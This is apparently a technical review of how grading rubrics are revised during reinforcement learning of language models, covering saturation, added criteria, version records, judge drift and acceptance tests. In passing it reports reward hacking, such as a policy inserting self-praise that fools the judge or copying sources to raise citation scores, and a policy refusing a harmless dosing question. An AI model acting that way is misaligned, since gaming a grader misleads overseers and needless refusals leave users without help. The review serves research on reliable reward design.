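| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
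| Reward, first version | 12/14 (0.86) | 9/14 (0.64) | 9/14 (0.64) | 5/14 (0.36) |
| Reward, second version | 15/17 (0.88) | 12/17 (0.71) | 9/17 (0.53) | 5/17 (0.29) |
| Advantage, first version | 1.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.51 |
| Advantage, second version | 1.28 | 0.47 | −0.34 | −1.42 |

Training slightly reinforced answer C, which leaves the patient at home, under the first version of the rubric but discouraged it under the second. A smaller increase in the weight of emergency care would have had the same effect, because C falls below the group's mean once that weight passes 5.5.

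C's score also drops from 0.64 to 0.53, although the answer hasn't changed. The mean score of the group drops from 0.625 to 0.603. A developer who watched only the training curve would think the model had got slightly worse, but the scores dropped because the rubric improved. Both versions give scores between 0 and 1, but a 0.6 from one doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from the other. The judge therefore needs to grade all the answers in a group under the same version. Otherwise, two identical copies of C, one graded under each version, would receive different advantages.

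A *rubric version* is one fixed combination of criterion texts, weights, combination rule, judge model and judge prompt. Replacing the judge creates a new version even if the physician's text stays the same, because a stricter judge can change the advantages just as a new weight can. A training run uses one version of a *static* rubric and several versions of an *evolving* rubric.

### Why a static rubric loses force

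Suppose that after a few hundred training steps, every answer to this prompt sends the user to emergency care. The criterion is now *saturated* and no longer affects the advantages, so raising its weight from 5 to 8 would not change them. Earlier in training, the same increase would have moved the policy away from answer C.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubrics* that a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that every answer scores badly, and so easy later that every answer scores well. In both cases the rewards hardly differ between answers, so GRPO gets little training signal.

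A static rubric also can't penalise faults that appear only during training. Huang and colleagues noticed one such fault, self-praise, in their early runs. The policy learns to write sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge scores the response as if they were true. Someone writing a rubric for a question about fever is unlikely to think of forbidding this in advance.

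*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also discusses solubility in acid, which the user didn't ask about, gets the same 9 points. An answer that adds "This reaction is specific to CO2" also gets 9, though Rezaei and colleagues consider the remark a useful addition that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a mistake. A chemist reviewing the new criteria would probably catch it.

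### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues start from human-written rubrics and add to them at every training step. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier one. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight extra criteria, which count towards the reward for that step. When training returns to the same prompt, the method starts again from the human rubric, so it rarely uses the same version twice.

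Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained twice, once on general prompts and once on science and mathematics. The last two rows of the table are for the model trained on science and mathematics. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the trained model's answers with reference answers.

| Test | Untrained | Static human rubric | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
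| AlpacaEval, wins adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, wins | 50.0% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| Human rubrics for new general prompts | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Human rubrics for new science prompts | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, correct answers | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |

The results on human rubrics are the most reassuring because these test rubrics contain none of the added criteria. The policy therefore improved by the original standard while the rubrics it trained on were changing.

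Most of the AlpacaEval gain disappears when the win rate is adjusted for response length. Training on the static rubric raised the win rate by 16 points, but none of that gain remains after the adjustment. The added criteria brought another 8.6 points before the adjustment and 2.4 after it. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the gain of 1.9 points there is about four questions.

Training results depend on how the new criteria are found. When o3-mini looked for them in one answer at a time instead of a pair, the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1%, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell to 33.6%, below the untrained model's.

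Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of many criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the training update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. Each correct addition lowers that limit. They assume that the new criteria belong to the true set and have the right weights, but the limewater example shows that this can't be taken for granted.

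*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises rubrics while training a research agent, which searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes an initial rubric from what it finds. These criteria apply throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest reports and proposes more criteria. Positive ones reward useful facts the agent has found, and negative ones penalise new faults, such as copying a source word for word to raise the citation score. The system then discards any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and, of the rest, keeps a limited number whose scores vary most.

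The finished model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. Changing the rubric seems to account for only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, although the gap widened as training went on.

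The revisions don't have to come from a stronger model. Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, both to write criteria and to judge. The policy still gained 4.4 points after 1,000 training steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

*EvoRubric* (2026), which is unrelated to the almost identically named system by Ding and colleagues, compares the gain from revising a rubric during training with the gain from having experts write it. Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-8B scored 38.89 on HealthBench after training on static model-written rubrics and 41.83 after training on static expert-written ones. It scored 44.64 when the expert rubrics also gained new criteria during training. Revising the expert rubrics therefore raised the score about as much (2.81 points) as using expert rubrics instead of model-written ones (2.94 points).

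### Different answers aren't always better or worse

These methods all select criteria on which the current answers differ, but answers can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. For example, "Has an even number of paragraphs" would split many groups of answers about in half. Training on that criterion would teach the policy to write an even number of paragraphs, which wouldn't make its answers better.

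Ding and colleagues face this risk because they train a second model to write rubrics and reward it for spreading out the scores. To keep it from inventing arbitrary criteria, they also reward it for writing rubrics that resemble an existing one, cover varied topics, and help the policy revise its answers. They report that a version without the existing rubric still improved the policy, but that version has much less to prevent drift.

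*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses a stricter test. A new criterion counts as valid only if some answers meet it, others don't, and those that meet it tend to be correct. The model that writes the criteria earns a reward equal to the share of its criteria that are valid. The paragraph criterion would fail this test, but the test requires an answer key, which most users of rubrics lack.

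A sensible criterion can mislead training if answers score differently on it because the model has learned to fool the judge in some of them. Yang and colleagues suspected this when they gave extra weight to criteria on which answers in the same group scored differently.

### Replacing only saturated criteria

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) change the rubric as little as possible, replacing only the criteria that have become saturated.

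The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes video scripts from short creative briefs. Language models produced the briefs and the rubrics, so the rubrics don't encode expert judgment. Each brief has its own rubric of three to eight criteria, and a script can earn partial points on a criterion.

For each brief, the policy writes eight scripts and a judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades them. If all eight get full points on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with a new one worth the same number of points, based on a difference in quality among the scripts that the other criteria don't measure. It can replace up to three criteria at a time. Before the policy learns from the scripts, the judge grades them on the new criteria and keeps their scores on the others. If every script does badly on a criterion, it stays, because the policy may still need to learn it.

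In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the elements requested in the brief. The new criterion gave points for an ending that explained the earlier clues. One script explained them and kept full points. Another got none because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which didn't account for the supernatural events.

The researchers compared replacements that reward a desirable quality, replacements that penalise an observed flaw, and a mixture of the two. They also tried a slower version of RARE that revises one shared rubric for each type of video. GPT-5.4 scored scripts for 596 new briefs on twelve fixed measures. The scores in the table are means over four training runs with different random seeds, except for the untrained model's score.

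| Rubric used in training | Score | Difference from static |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.66 | – |
| **One rubric per brief** | | |
| Static | 71.98 | – |
| RARE, penalising flaws | 75.80 | +3.82 |
| RARE, mixture | 74.63 | +2.65 |
| RARE, rewarding qualities | 73.96 | +1.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 | −1.61 |
| **One rubric per type of video** | | |
| Static | 72.81 | – |
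| RARE | 73.89 | +1.08 |
| Meta Policy Optimization, adapted | 71.61 | −1.20 |

The best version gained between 3.55 and 4.02 points on each of the three types of video, so the average gain doesn't come from one unusual type. The advantage of penalising flaws fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics contain too few criteria about what to avoid. Among the new criteria that had lowered at least one script's score and came up again unchanged, those that penalised flaws were also less likely to become saturated later (24.5%) than those that rewarded qualities (34.1%).

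A replacement doesn't always restore the training signal. In 3,336 rounds of replacement with flaw criteria, the new criteria separated the eight scripts in 78.2% of rounds. The scripts' average score fell from 100% of the available points on the old criteria to 82% on the new ones. Because the reward falls whenever a replacement works, as it did in the fever example, only a fixed test can show whether the policy is improving.

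GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect its own taste. Two checks suggest that its taste doesn't explain all of the gain. Claude Sonnet 5, comparing scripts without knowing their source, also preferred the ones from RARE. In the second check, five doctoral students in computer science read 60 pairs of scripts. Most of them preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the static rubric's in 13, and the other nine were undecided. Counting each undecided pair as half a win gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The students weren't screenwriters, and all the scripts came from a single seed. On two other writing tasks, also with one seed each, RARE scored only slightly higher than a static rubric, with 8.34 against 8.26 on a 10-point scale and 4.26 against 4.15 on a 5-point scale.

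### Why did two earlier methods do worse?

Surprisingly, two methods for improving a rubric did worse than leaving it unchanged. One, Meta Policy Optimization, repeatedly analyses graded answers and merges its refinements into a shared rubric. The other, from DR Tulu, had beaten a static rubric in DR Tulu's own experiments.

Part of the reason may be that Tian and colleagues adapted both methods to a task their inventors hadn't chosen. DR Tulu's criteria draw on facts found by searching the web, and a script about a ghost needs few of those. The methods also allocate points differently. The adapted DR Tulu added up to five new criteria each time a brief came up in training, on top of up to five stored ones and the original three to eight, so the original requirements could easily end up with less than half the points. RARE gives a new criterion only the points of a saturated one, which weren't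 affecting the advantages. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by limiting the points that DR Tulu's added criteria can carry.

### What if the old criterion still matters?

A perfect score in one group doesn't prove that the policy has mastered a requirement. If the policy omits the recommendation to seek emergency care in one answer out of ten, all eight answers in a group will include it 43% of the time. RARE could then delete the most important criterion in the fever rubric. This mistake is more common with smaller groups. When the researchers looked at only four of their eight scripts, 13.2% of the apparent saturation was false.

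Tian and colleagues checked whether the policy still met 1,210 criteria that RARE had replaced. At the end of training, 90.4% of new scripts earned full points on all the criteria removed in a given round, so about one in ten fell short on at least one. Some of these failures would have occurred anyway, because RARE picks criteria to replace immediately after a perfect group, and the next group will usually be a little worse. A static run tested on the same criteria would show how much the deletion itself contributed, but the paper doesn't report one.

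For a ghost story, this is a reasonable trade-off for better endings. For emergency care, a developer could mark the criterion as permanent, as *AMARIS* (2026) does with its "anchor" criteria. Keeping a saturated criterion has little downside, because it has no effect while every answer meets it and it penalises any answer that doesn't.

### Two branches from one checkpoint

The four-seed comparison shows that a whole series of rubric replacements helped, but it can't isolate the effect of any one revision, because two complete runs use different random samples and their rubrics and policies diverge at the same time.

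Tian and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on the shared rubrics. At the first accepted revision for each type of video, they saved the policy and continued training from it twice, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one. Both runs started with the same model, optimizer state (the running averages that help set the size of each update), random state and order of prompts. Neither rubric changed again. After 20 more steps, the run with the revised rubric scored higher for all three types of video. Its average lead was 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20.

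This design isolates the effect of a rubric version because only the rubric differs when the branches separate. If the policy had already been improving quickly when the revised rubric was introduced, the old-rubric branch would have improved quickly too. The comparison also uses the same fixed measures for both branches, so it doesn't compare scores from two versions of the rubric.

The result is still somewhat uncertain because the difference of 0.79 points on a 100-point scale is small and there was only one pair of branches for each type of video. Once the policies differ slightly, they write different scripts, and chance can widen the gap. A third branch with the old rubric and a different random seed would show how far two runs diverge by chance. The experiment also covers only the shared rubrics, which gained 1.08 points over a full run, and not the per-brief replacements that produced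 the larger gain of 3.82.

### Training again on the final version

If revising a rubric improves it, a developer might hope to run the revision process once, save the final version and train later models on it from the start. Fan and Yoon tried this with MetaRubric.

MetaRubric, whose deletion test showed that judges give credit for missing content, also changes its rubric between stages of training. A language model reads the policy's answers and clarifies criteria that proved ambiguous, without changing what they require. Groups of similar criteria also gain weight if the policy fails them more often than average, and lose weight otherwise. With the published HealthBench settings, no weight can rise more than 20% above its starting value, so the increases are much smaller than the one from 5 to 8 in the fever example.

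During training on HealthBench, 4,727 of 10,448 criteria (45.2%) changed at least once, and the average criterion grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. The share with new wording may be lower, because the count includes changes to a label that records how the criterion applies to a copy of the prompt with one fact altered. The share of criteria with any change was 60.6% on a dental dataset and 29.8% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts.

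The 4,727 HealthBench changes are hard to reconcile with the published settings, which allow at most one proposed revision between stages. HealthBench usually has about ten criteria per conversation, which implies a training set of about 1,000 conversations. With nine conversations per update and at most three passes through the data, training would involve at most about 350 updates, far too few for that many changes at one per stage. Perhaps the limit applies to each prompt separately, or the reported run used other settings.

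Fan and Yoon then trained Qwen3-4B again with the final rubric and no further revisions. For the dental X-ray questions in MMOral-OPG, they used the version of the model that accepts images. The table also includes two runs with the initial rubric for comparison. Scores marked "about" are the full method's scores minus the reported drops.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
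|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Initial rubric, with MetaRubric's other features | about 9.85 | about 21.95 |
| Initial rubric, with an ordinary judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Rubric revised during training (full MetaRubric) | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Retraining on the final rubric from the start recovered only 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of updates is a valuable part of the method. They suggest that requirements emphasised late in training may give a different training signal when they apply from the start.

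In the other rows, ordinary training on the initial rubric recovered 41% and 45% of the gains by the same measure. So the final rubric did worse than the one it was supposed to improve. Fan and Yoon don't make clear whether the retraining run kept MetaRubric's evidence checks, fact questions and altered prompts, or used an ordinary judge. It is therefore uncertain whether the 9.04 should be compared with the 9.85 or the 10.56, though it is lower than both.

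Each of these scores comes from one seed, as Fan and Yoon acknowledge, so a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The gap between 9.85 and 13.02 is larger and easier to interpret, because those two runs differ only in the rubric revision. But each of those runs also used only one seed.

Another reason for doubt is that MetaRubric is supposed to preserve the meaning of every criterion and limits changes in weight, so the first and last versions of a rubric should have nearly the same requirements. It is hard to see why such a modest revision would help so much when made gradually but hardly at all when the final version is used from the start. Either the revisions changed the requirements more than the method is meant to allow, the runs differed in some other way, or luck played a part.

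### Does the order of versions matter?

The fever example shows that timing can matter for a single update. Raising the weight of emergency care reverses C's advantage while some answers still omit emergency care, but changes no advantage once they all include it. Fan and Yoon's experiment doesn't establish whether the order of many versions affects the finished model. They compared a changing rubric with a fixed one, so the difference could come from the order, the larger variety of criteria or change of any sort.

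A plausible explanation is that MetaRubric helps because the rubric changes at all, whatever the changes are. Yang and colleagues improved results late in training by leaving out criteria at random, so their rubric versions came in no meaningful order. If MetaRubric helps for the same reason, its versions would work about as well in shuffled order.

A developer who has saved every rubric version from a successful run could distinguish between these explanations by training new copies of the policy on those versions in different ways.

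| How the new copy is trained | What a result as good as the original run would suggest |
|---|---|
| On the final version throughout | The last wording and weights are enough |
| On the criteria from all versions together | Variety is enough |
| On the same versions in random order | Change is enough, whatever the order |
| On the same versions in the original order | The sequence can be reused |

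If even the original order failed to reproduce the gain, each version of the rubric probably suited the mistakes one particular policy was making at the time. A copy with a different seed makes different mistakes, or makes them at different times. The recorded sequence would then be of little use for training another model, and the developer would have to repeat the whole revision process. Fan and Yoon tested only the first row.

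Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for a gradual approach in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Adding the fourth criterion, for example, cuts the third's weight from a half to a sixth. Training therefore emphasizes one new requirement at a time while still rewarding the policy for meeting the earlier ones.

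By step 1,300, stories from the model trained with a changing rubric beat the untrained model's in about 75% of comparisons. With a static rubric, the win rate levelled off between 55% and 65%. Both results are averages over five seeds, so they are more reliable than MetaRubric's. Human readers preferred the changing-rubric model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

However, this comparison changes the scoring method as well as the rubric. With the static rubric, each story received its own score. In the new method, a frozen copy of the untrained model compares the stories in pairs, and each story is rewarded for the share of comparisons it wins. If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the stories become, so the rewards can't saturate in the usual way. That alone could keep training going after a static score has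 stopped separating the stories.

The comparison also sets a gradual rubric against a complete one, without testing different orders. Motwani and colleagues would have more direct evidence that order matters if the same criteria, with the same pairwise rewards, worked less well when introduced in reverse.

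## How can a rubric change be tested and recorded?

A developer can train a new model on the same sequence of rubric versions only if someone has saved them. Saved versions also help explain a model's later behaviour. If a medical chatbot starts refusing simple questions about missed doses, its developer will want to know whether someone changed a criterion shortly before, and why.

### The version record

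This invented record describes the change to the fever rubric that raised the weight of emergency care from 5 to 8.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion texts and identifiers | F1: "Sends the user to emergency care" | See exactly what the judge checked |
| Weights | F1 +8 (previously +5), F2 +3, F3 +2, F4 −4 | Redo the addition |
| Combination rule | Points earned ÷ 17, no vetoes | Turn the verdicts into a reward |
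| Judge model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 0 | Repeat the grading |
| Judge prompt | Full text | Check what the judge counted as "met" |
| Author and approver | One physician each | Ask them about the criterion |
| Reason for the change | "Training reinforced answers that left the user at home" | Check whether the change solved the problem |
| Training steps | 401 to 900 | Match the change to the policy's behaviour |

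A criterion should keep its identifier when only its weight changes. If its requirement changes, it is safer to give it a new identifier and record which one it replaces. Otherwise, a chart of how often the policy meets criterion F3 could show results for two different requirements as a single line.

It is hard to record the training steps at which each rubric version was used. Some systems revise the rubric in the background while training continues, so an answer may be graded with the previous version. With instance-specific rubrics, each prompt also has its own sequence of versions. The simplest solution is to store the version number with every graded answer.

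### When the judge changes without notice

A provider's silent update to a hosted judge changes the rubric version, even if the developer's file stays the same, because the judge may give different verdicts. Changes to the judge's prompt can also affect verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make judges more consistent, and that changing the rating scale affected their reliability.

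Shan and Shao point out that a criterion's meaning can shift even when its text stays the same, partly because the policy's answers change. Early in training, for example, answers might explain why a stiff neck is dangerous or not mention it. If the policy later learns to write "this could be serious", the verdict depends on whether the judge accepts that as an explanation. Shan and Shao propose periodically comparing the scores with human labels or with those of a fixed, capable judge. If the rank correlation falls too far below its starting value, someone audits the rubric or a model rewrites it.

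*Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades. The developer keeps a small set of answers with human labels and has the current judge regrade them regularly. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a shift in the judge's agreement with the labels suggests that the judge has changed. If agreement holds steady while scores on new answers fall, the system has probably changed. The method uses a statistical test that the developer can check as often as they like without exceeding a chosen rate of false alarms.

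Using the same settings in two domains, the method worked on two real changes: a silent update of the judge model and a stricter prompt. It is weaker when a judge becomes stricter on only one topic, because a small set may contain few answers on that topic. The human labels can also go out of date.

### Linking scores across versions

A developer can compare scores from two versions by grading one fixed set of answers under both. Suppose the set averages 0.70 under the first version and 0.62 under the second. The second is then 0.08 stricter on these answers, so a new model that scores 0.66 under it has probably improved on an older model that scored 0.70 under the first. The set should include both weak and strong answers, because a version may be stricter only with the strong ones. The developer also has to grade the set before the provider withdraws the old judge.

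*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies the same idea to human raters. People rated research ideas in two waves, and one control idea appeared in both. If a participant rated it one point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's other second-wave ratings. This correction is easy to check, but it assumes that a person's standards shifted equally for every idea. A careless rating of the control idea would also distort all of that person's corrected ratings.

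Educational testing uses a method called common-item equating when nobody can grade the same answers under both versions. Students in different years sit different exams that share some questions. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, and the rest of the difference in marks reflects how much the exams differ in difficulty.

Suppose a developer scores January's answers on a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, then replaces two of the criteria. January's answers met 60% of the original ten and 60% of the eight that were kept. June's answers meet 70% of those eight and 30% of the two new ones, for a total score of 62%. The total has risen by only 2 percentage points, but the shared criteria suggest an improvement of about 10.

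This calculation assumes that the shared criteria are typical of the whole rubric and that the judge still applies them in the same way. The first assumption fails in a method like RARE, which replaces only saturated criteria. Scores on those criteria had no room to improve, so the gain on the shared criteria overstates the gain on the full old rubric. The second assumption fails if the judge has changed.

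Equating also fails when the new version rewards different things. In the fever example, answers B and C both scored 9/14 under the first version, but they score 12/17 and 9/17 under the second. No formula can convert 9/14 into both numbers. A developer can still match the average scores of the two versions, but that doesn't make individual scores equivalent, just as matching the averages of a chemistry exam and a history exam wouldn't make a 60 in chemistry equivalent to a 60 in history. In such cases, it is better to report each answer's score under both versions.

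### Graders who change their minds

Human graders can also change what a criterion means without editing it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift* and appears to be the first paper to describe it for language model outputs.

Nine people recruited through a Twitter post each had up to 40 minutes to try EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging outputs. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool then selects the code or judge prompts that best match those marks. All nine participants had built products with language models, and they included software engineers, machine-learning scientists and consultants. In the standard task, the outputs came from GPT-3.5, which had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described them.

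Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them initially failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they required only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether a model should list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

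Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, but grading first didn't end the revisions. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants changed them in response to particular outputs, but nobody graded for long enough to test this. The study was small and doesn't show how often experts in medicine or law would change their criteria.

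Because of this problem, later tools start from examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives criteria by comparing outputs that people have scored. It looks for features that outputs with the same score share and features that distinguish outputs with different scores. The resulting rules must account for every output, because good observations about a few of them aren't enough for scoring.

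### When is a change learning?

The participant who noticed the "#Nike" problem found a real gap in the criterion, and closing it would help other graders. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing it. Lowering the standard for that reason would be a serious mistake in training, because the policy would earn a higher reward for the same errors.

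*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives a clearer case of inconsistency. Over two rounds, people who evaluated chatbots became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. For example, they confused correctness with depth. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to treat having many sources as a sign of credibility without checking whether they were real or relevant.

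A developer can test a proposed change by asking the expert to write down the new rule and regrade earlier answers with it. Shankar and colleagues also recommend regrading, and note that teachers do it when they revise a marking scheme. If the expert can't state the rule, or doesn't want to apply it to earlier answers, the change probably reflects inconsistent grading. A second expert should also review the rule alongside answers from a different model, because someone who has read only one model's answers may have got used to its faults.

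Grades can be consistent without reflecting what the grader thinks. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks, despite not thinking it was bad. The participant should have changed the earlier marks and recorded why.

### Keeping some criteria fixed

*AMARIS* combines the permanent "anchor" criteria described earlier with an adaptive set that a language model can edit. GPT-OSS-120B grades the policy's answers and writes a report on each, looking for reward hacking and flaws in the rubric. GPT-5.1 summarises the reports, searches the records of earlier training steps, and then edits the adaptive set. It can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria.

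Each edit's log entry contains a diagnosis, the reason for the change, the history that GPT-5.1 consulted, the complete new adaptive set, and the *intended effect*, which is what the policy should learn from the edit. The intended effect is particularly useful because it is a checkable prediction.

In one of the paper's examples, a user has missed a dose of amoxicillin and asks whether to double the next one. The policy refuses to answer and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The refusal earns points for avoiding dosing changes, recommending a professional and using cautious language. According to the log, an earlier attempt at the obvious repair, penalising refusals, had led to overly direct answers about dangerous doses.

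*AMARIS* therefore made a narrower change. It reduced the weight for recommending a professional from 0.75 to 0.40 and the weight for cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25. It added a criterion worth 0.90 for giving standard advice together with warning signs, and another that deducted 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without giving a next step or a medical reason. The anchor criterion against harmful advice stayed the same. The new answer told the user not to double the dose and explained what to do instead.

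The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows results for one rubric per field, shared by all the prompts in that field. A language model wrote each rubric at the start of training.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.0 | 22.7 | 45.2 |
| Initial rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised without access to the log | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
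| Final *AMARIS* rubric, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised with access to the log | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Revising the rubric with the log raised scores by about 2 points in science and medicine and 3 in writing, compared with keeping the initial rubric fixed. Revising it without the log hardly helped. The paper's headline gains of 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.0 on HealthBench are larger because they compare the best *AMARIS* result with other teams' methods.

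In *AMARIS*, training on the final rubric from the start recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain on the seven benchmarks tested. Fan and Yoon recovered at most about a fifth in a similar experiment with MetaRubric. The results may differ because *AMARIS* can add new requirements, which would give a new model more to learn from the final rubric, while MetaRubric is only supposed to clarify existing requirements. Nobody has tested this explanation. The error margins in the *AMARIS* paper come from testing the same trained model five times, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

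The log also made the edits steadier. The researchers counted short-term reversals, such as a large weight increase that the system undid within eight steps. Over three training runs, there were 118 reversals without the log and 75 with it, a drop of 36%. Fewer reversals don't prove that the edits were better, because the system should undo a bad edit quickly.

During training, the average number of safety criteria in the adaptive set fell from 4.0 to 2.2, while "bonus" criteria for optional extras, such as examples, rose from about 1 to 6.6. This is a good reason to keep essential safety requirements among the anchors. However, the experiments compared versions with and without the log but did not test removing the anchors, so the anchors' contribution is unknown.

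Recording the intended effects as numbers in the log would make them easier to check. For example, the entry for the amoxicillin edit could include a prediction that the refusal rate on harmless dosing questions will fall below 10% within 50 training steps, with no increase in unsafe advice on a fixed test.

### Tests before a change takes effect

A log helps people find a bad edit afterwards, while an acceptance test can stop it from reaching the policy.

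| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out answers | An edit that makes the judge less accurate | Effects on kinds of answers not in the test set |
| Check that the meaning is the same | A weaker, reversed or entirely new requirement | A faithful edit that the judge misapplies |
| Limit on the size of the edit | A sweeping rewrite | A change from "all" to "most" |
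| Limit on the shift in mean reward | A rubric that suddenly becomes much stricter or more lenient | A new ranking with the same mean |

*SkillCoach* (2026), which grades how AI agents use skills, tests each rubric change on held-out records of agents' work. In each round, a model studies 10 other records and proposes a change. The old and new versions then both grade the held-out records, and the new one replaces the old only if it meets four conditions. The system stops after three rejections in a row. The final rubric is the accepted version that did best on the held-out records, which isn't always the latest. Because the system uses those records to choose the final rubric, a fair estimate of that rubric's accuracy requires fresh ones.

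*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric edits that passed benchmark validation could still shift a judge's preferences elsewhere, and that these shifts could carry over into trained models. Held-out answers should therefore cover every field where the developer plans to use the rubric.

MetaRubric checks the meaning of an edit separately from its effect on agreement. A reviewing model compares the new wording with the original criterion and must reject any edit that weakens a requirement, rewards generic language or introduces a new goal, even if the edit improves agreement on held-out answers. This rule protects the expert's intention but would also block a necessary new requirement, such as asking about malaria. An expert should approve such an addition as a new criterion, not as a clarification.

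*RubricOpt* (2026) leaves the final decision on rubric edits to a program. The policy analyses its failures, proposes edits and audits the result, but the audit is only advisory. The program keeps the old wording unless the edit cites valid evidence, belongs to one of eight fixed factors and isn't too large. This is a sensible precaution when the model that proposes the edits also benefits from an easier rubric, but a small edit can still make a criterion much easier to meet.

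None of these systems appears to limit the shift in mean reward. *AMARIS* has a related rule that the positive weights should total at most 5, but in the paper's chemistry example they total 5.7 after an edit. The rule was only an instruction to the editing model, though a program could have enforced it.

A large shift in mean reward justifies reviewing a rubric edit, but not rejecting it automatically. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, successful replacements lowered the mean by design. The fever revision barely changed the mean but turned answer C's advantage negative. Counting the answers in a fixed set of groups whose advantage changes sign would be more informative. An expert could then read those answers and decide whether the new signs are right.

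All these checks take far fewer resources than training two copies of the policy from one checkpoint, as Tian and colleagues did. A developer could reserve that test for changes to the most important criteria.

### Public records

Published rubrics rarely come with a history as detailed as the version record above. The *AMARIS* paper prints complete rubrics from before and after four edits, with the reasons for each edit, so a reader can find the total of 5.7. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Readers can compare the versions, but they can't tell from the text alone which criteria, weights and judge were used to turn it into a reward.

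In medicine, the criteria could refer to clinical guidelines that have their own version histories. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Mutisya and colleagues' suggestion that physicians may disagree more when evaluations are based on expert opinion rather than version-controlled guidelines. A criterion about blood pressure could name the guideline, its edition and the relevant recommendation. If a new edition changed the recommended threshold, the developer could find every affected criterion with a search. An auditor could also check an old answer against the guideline in force when the judge graded it.

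Guideline references would probably improve auditing more than agreement, because HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often over missing information about the user than over unsettled medicine. A guideline can settle a question about the recommended dose, but physicians may still disagree if they don't know the patient's age.
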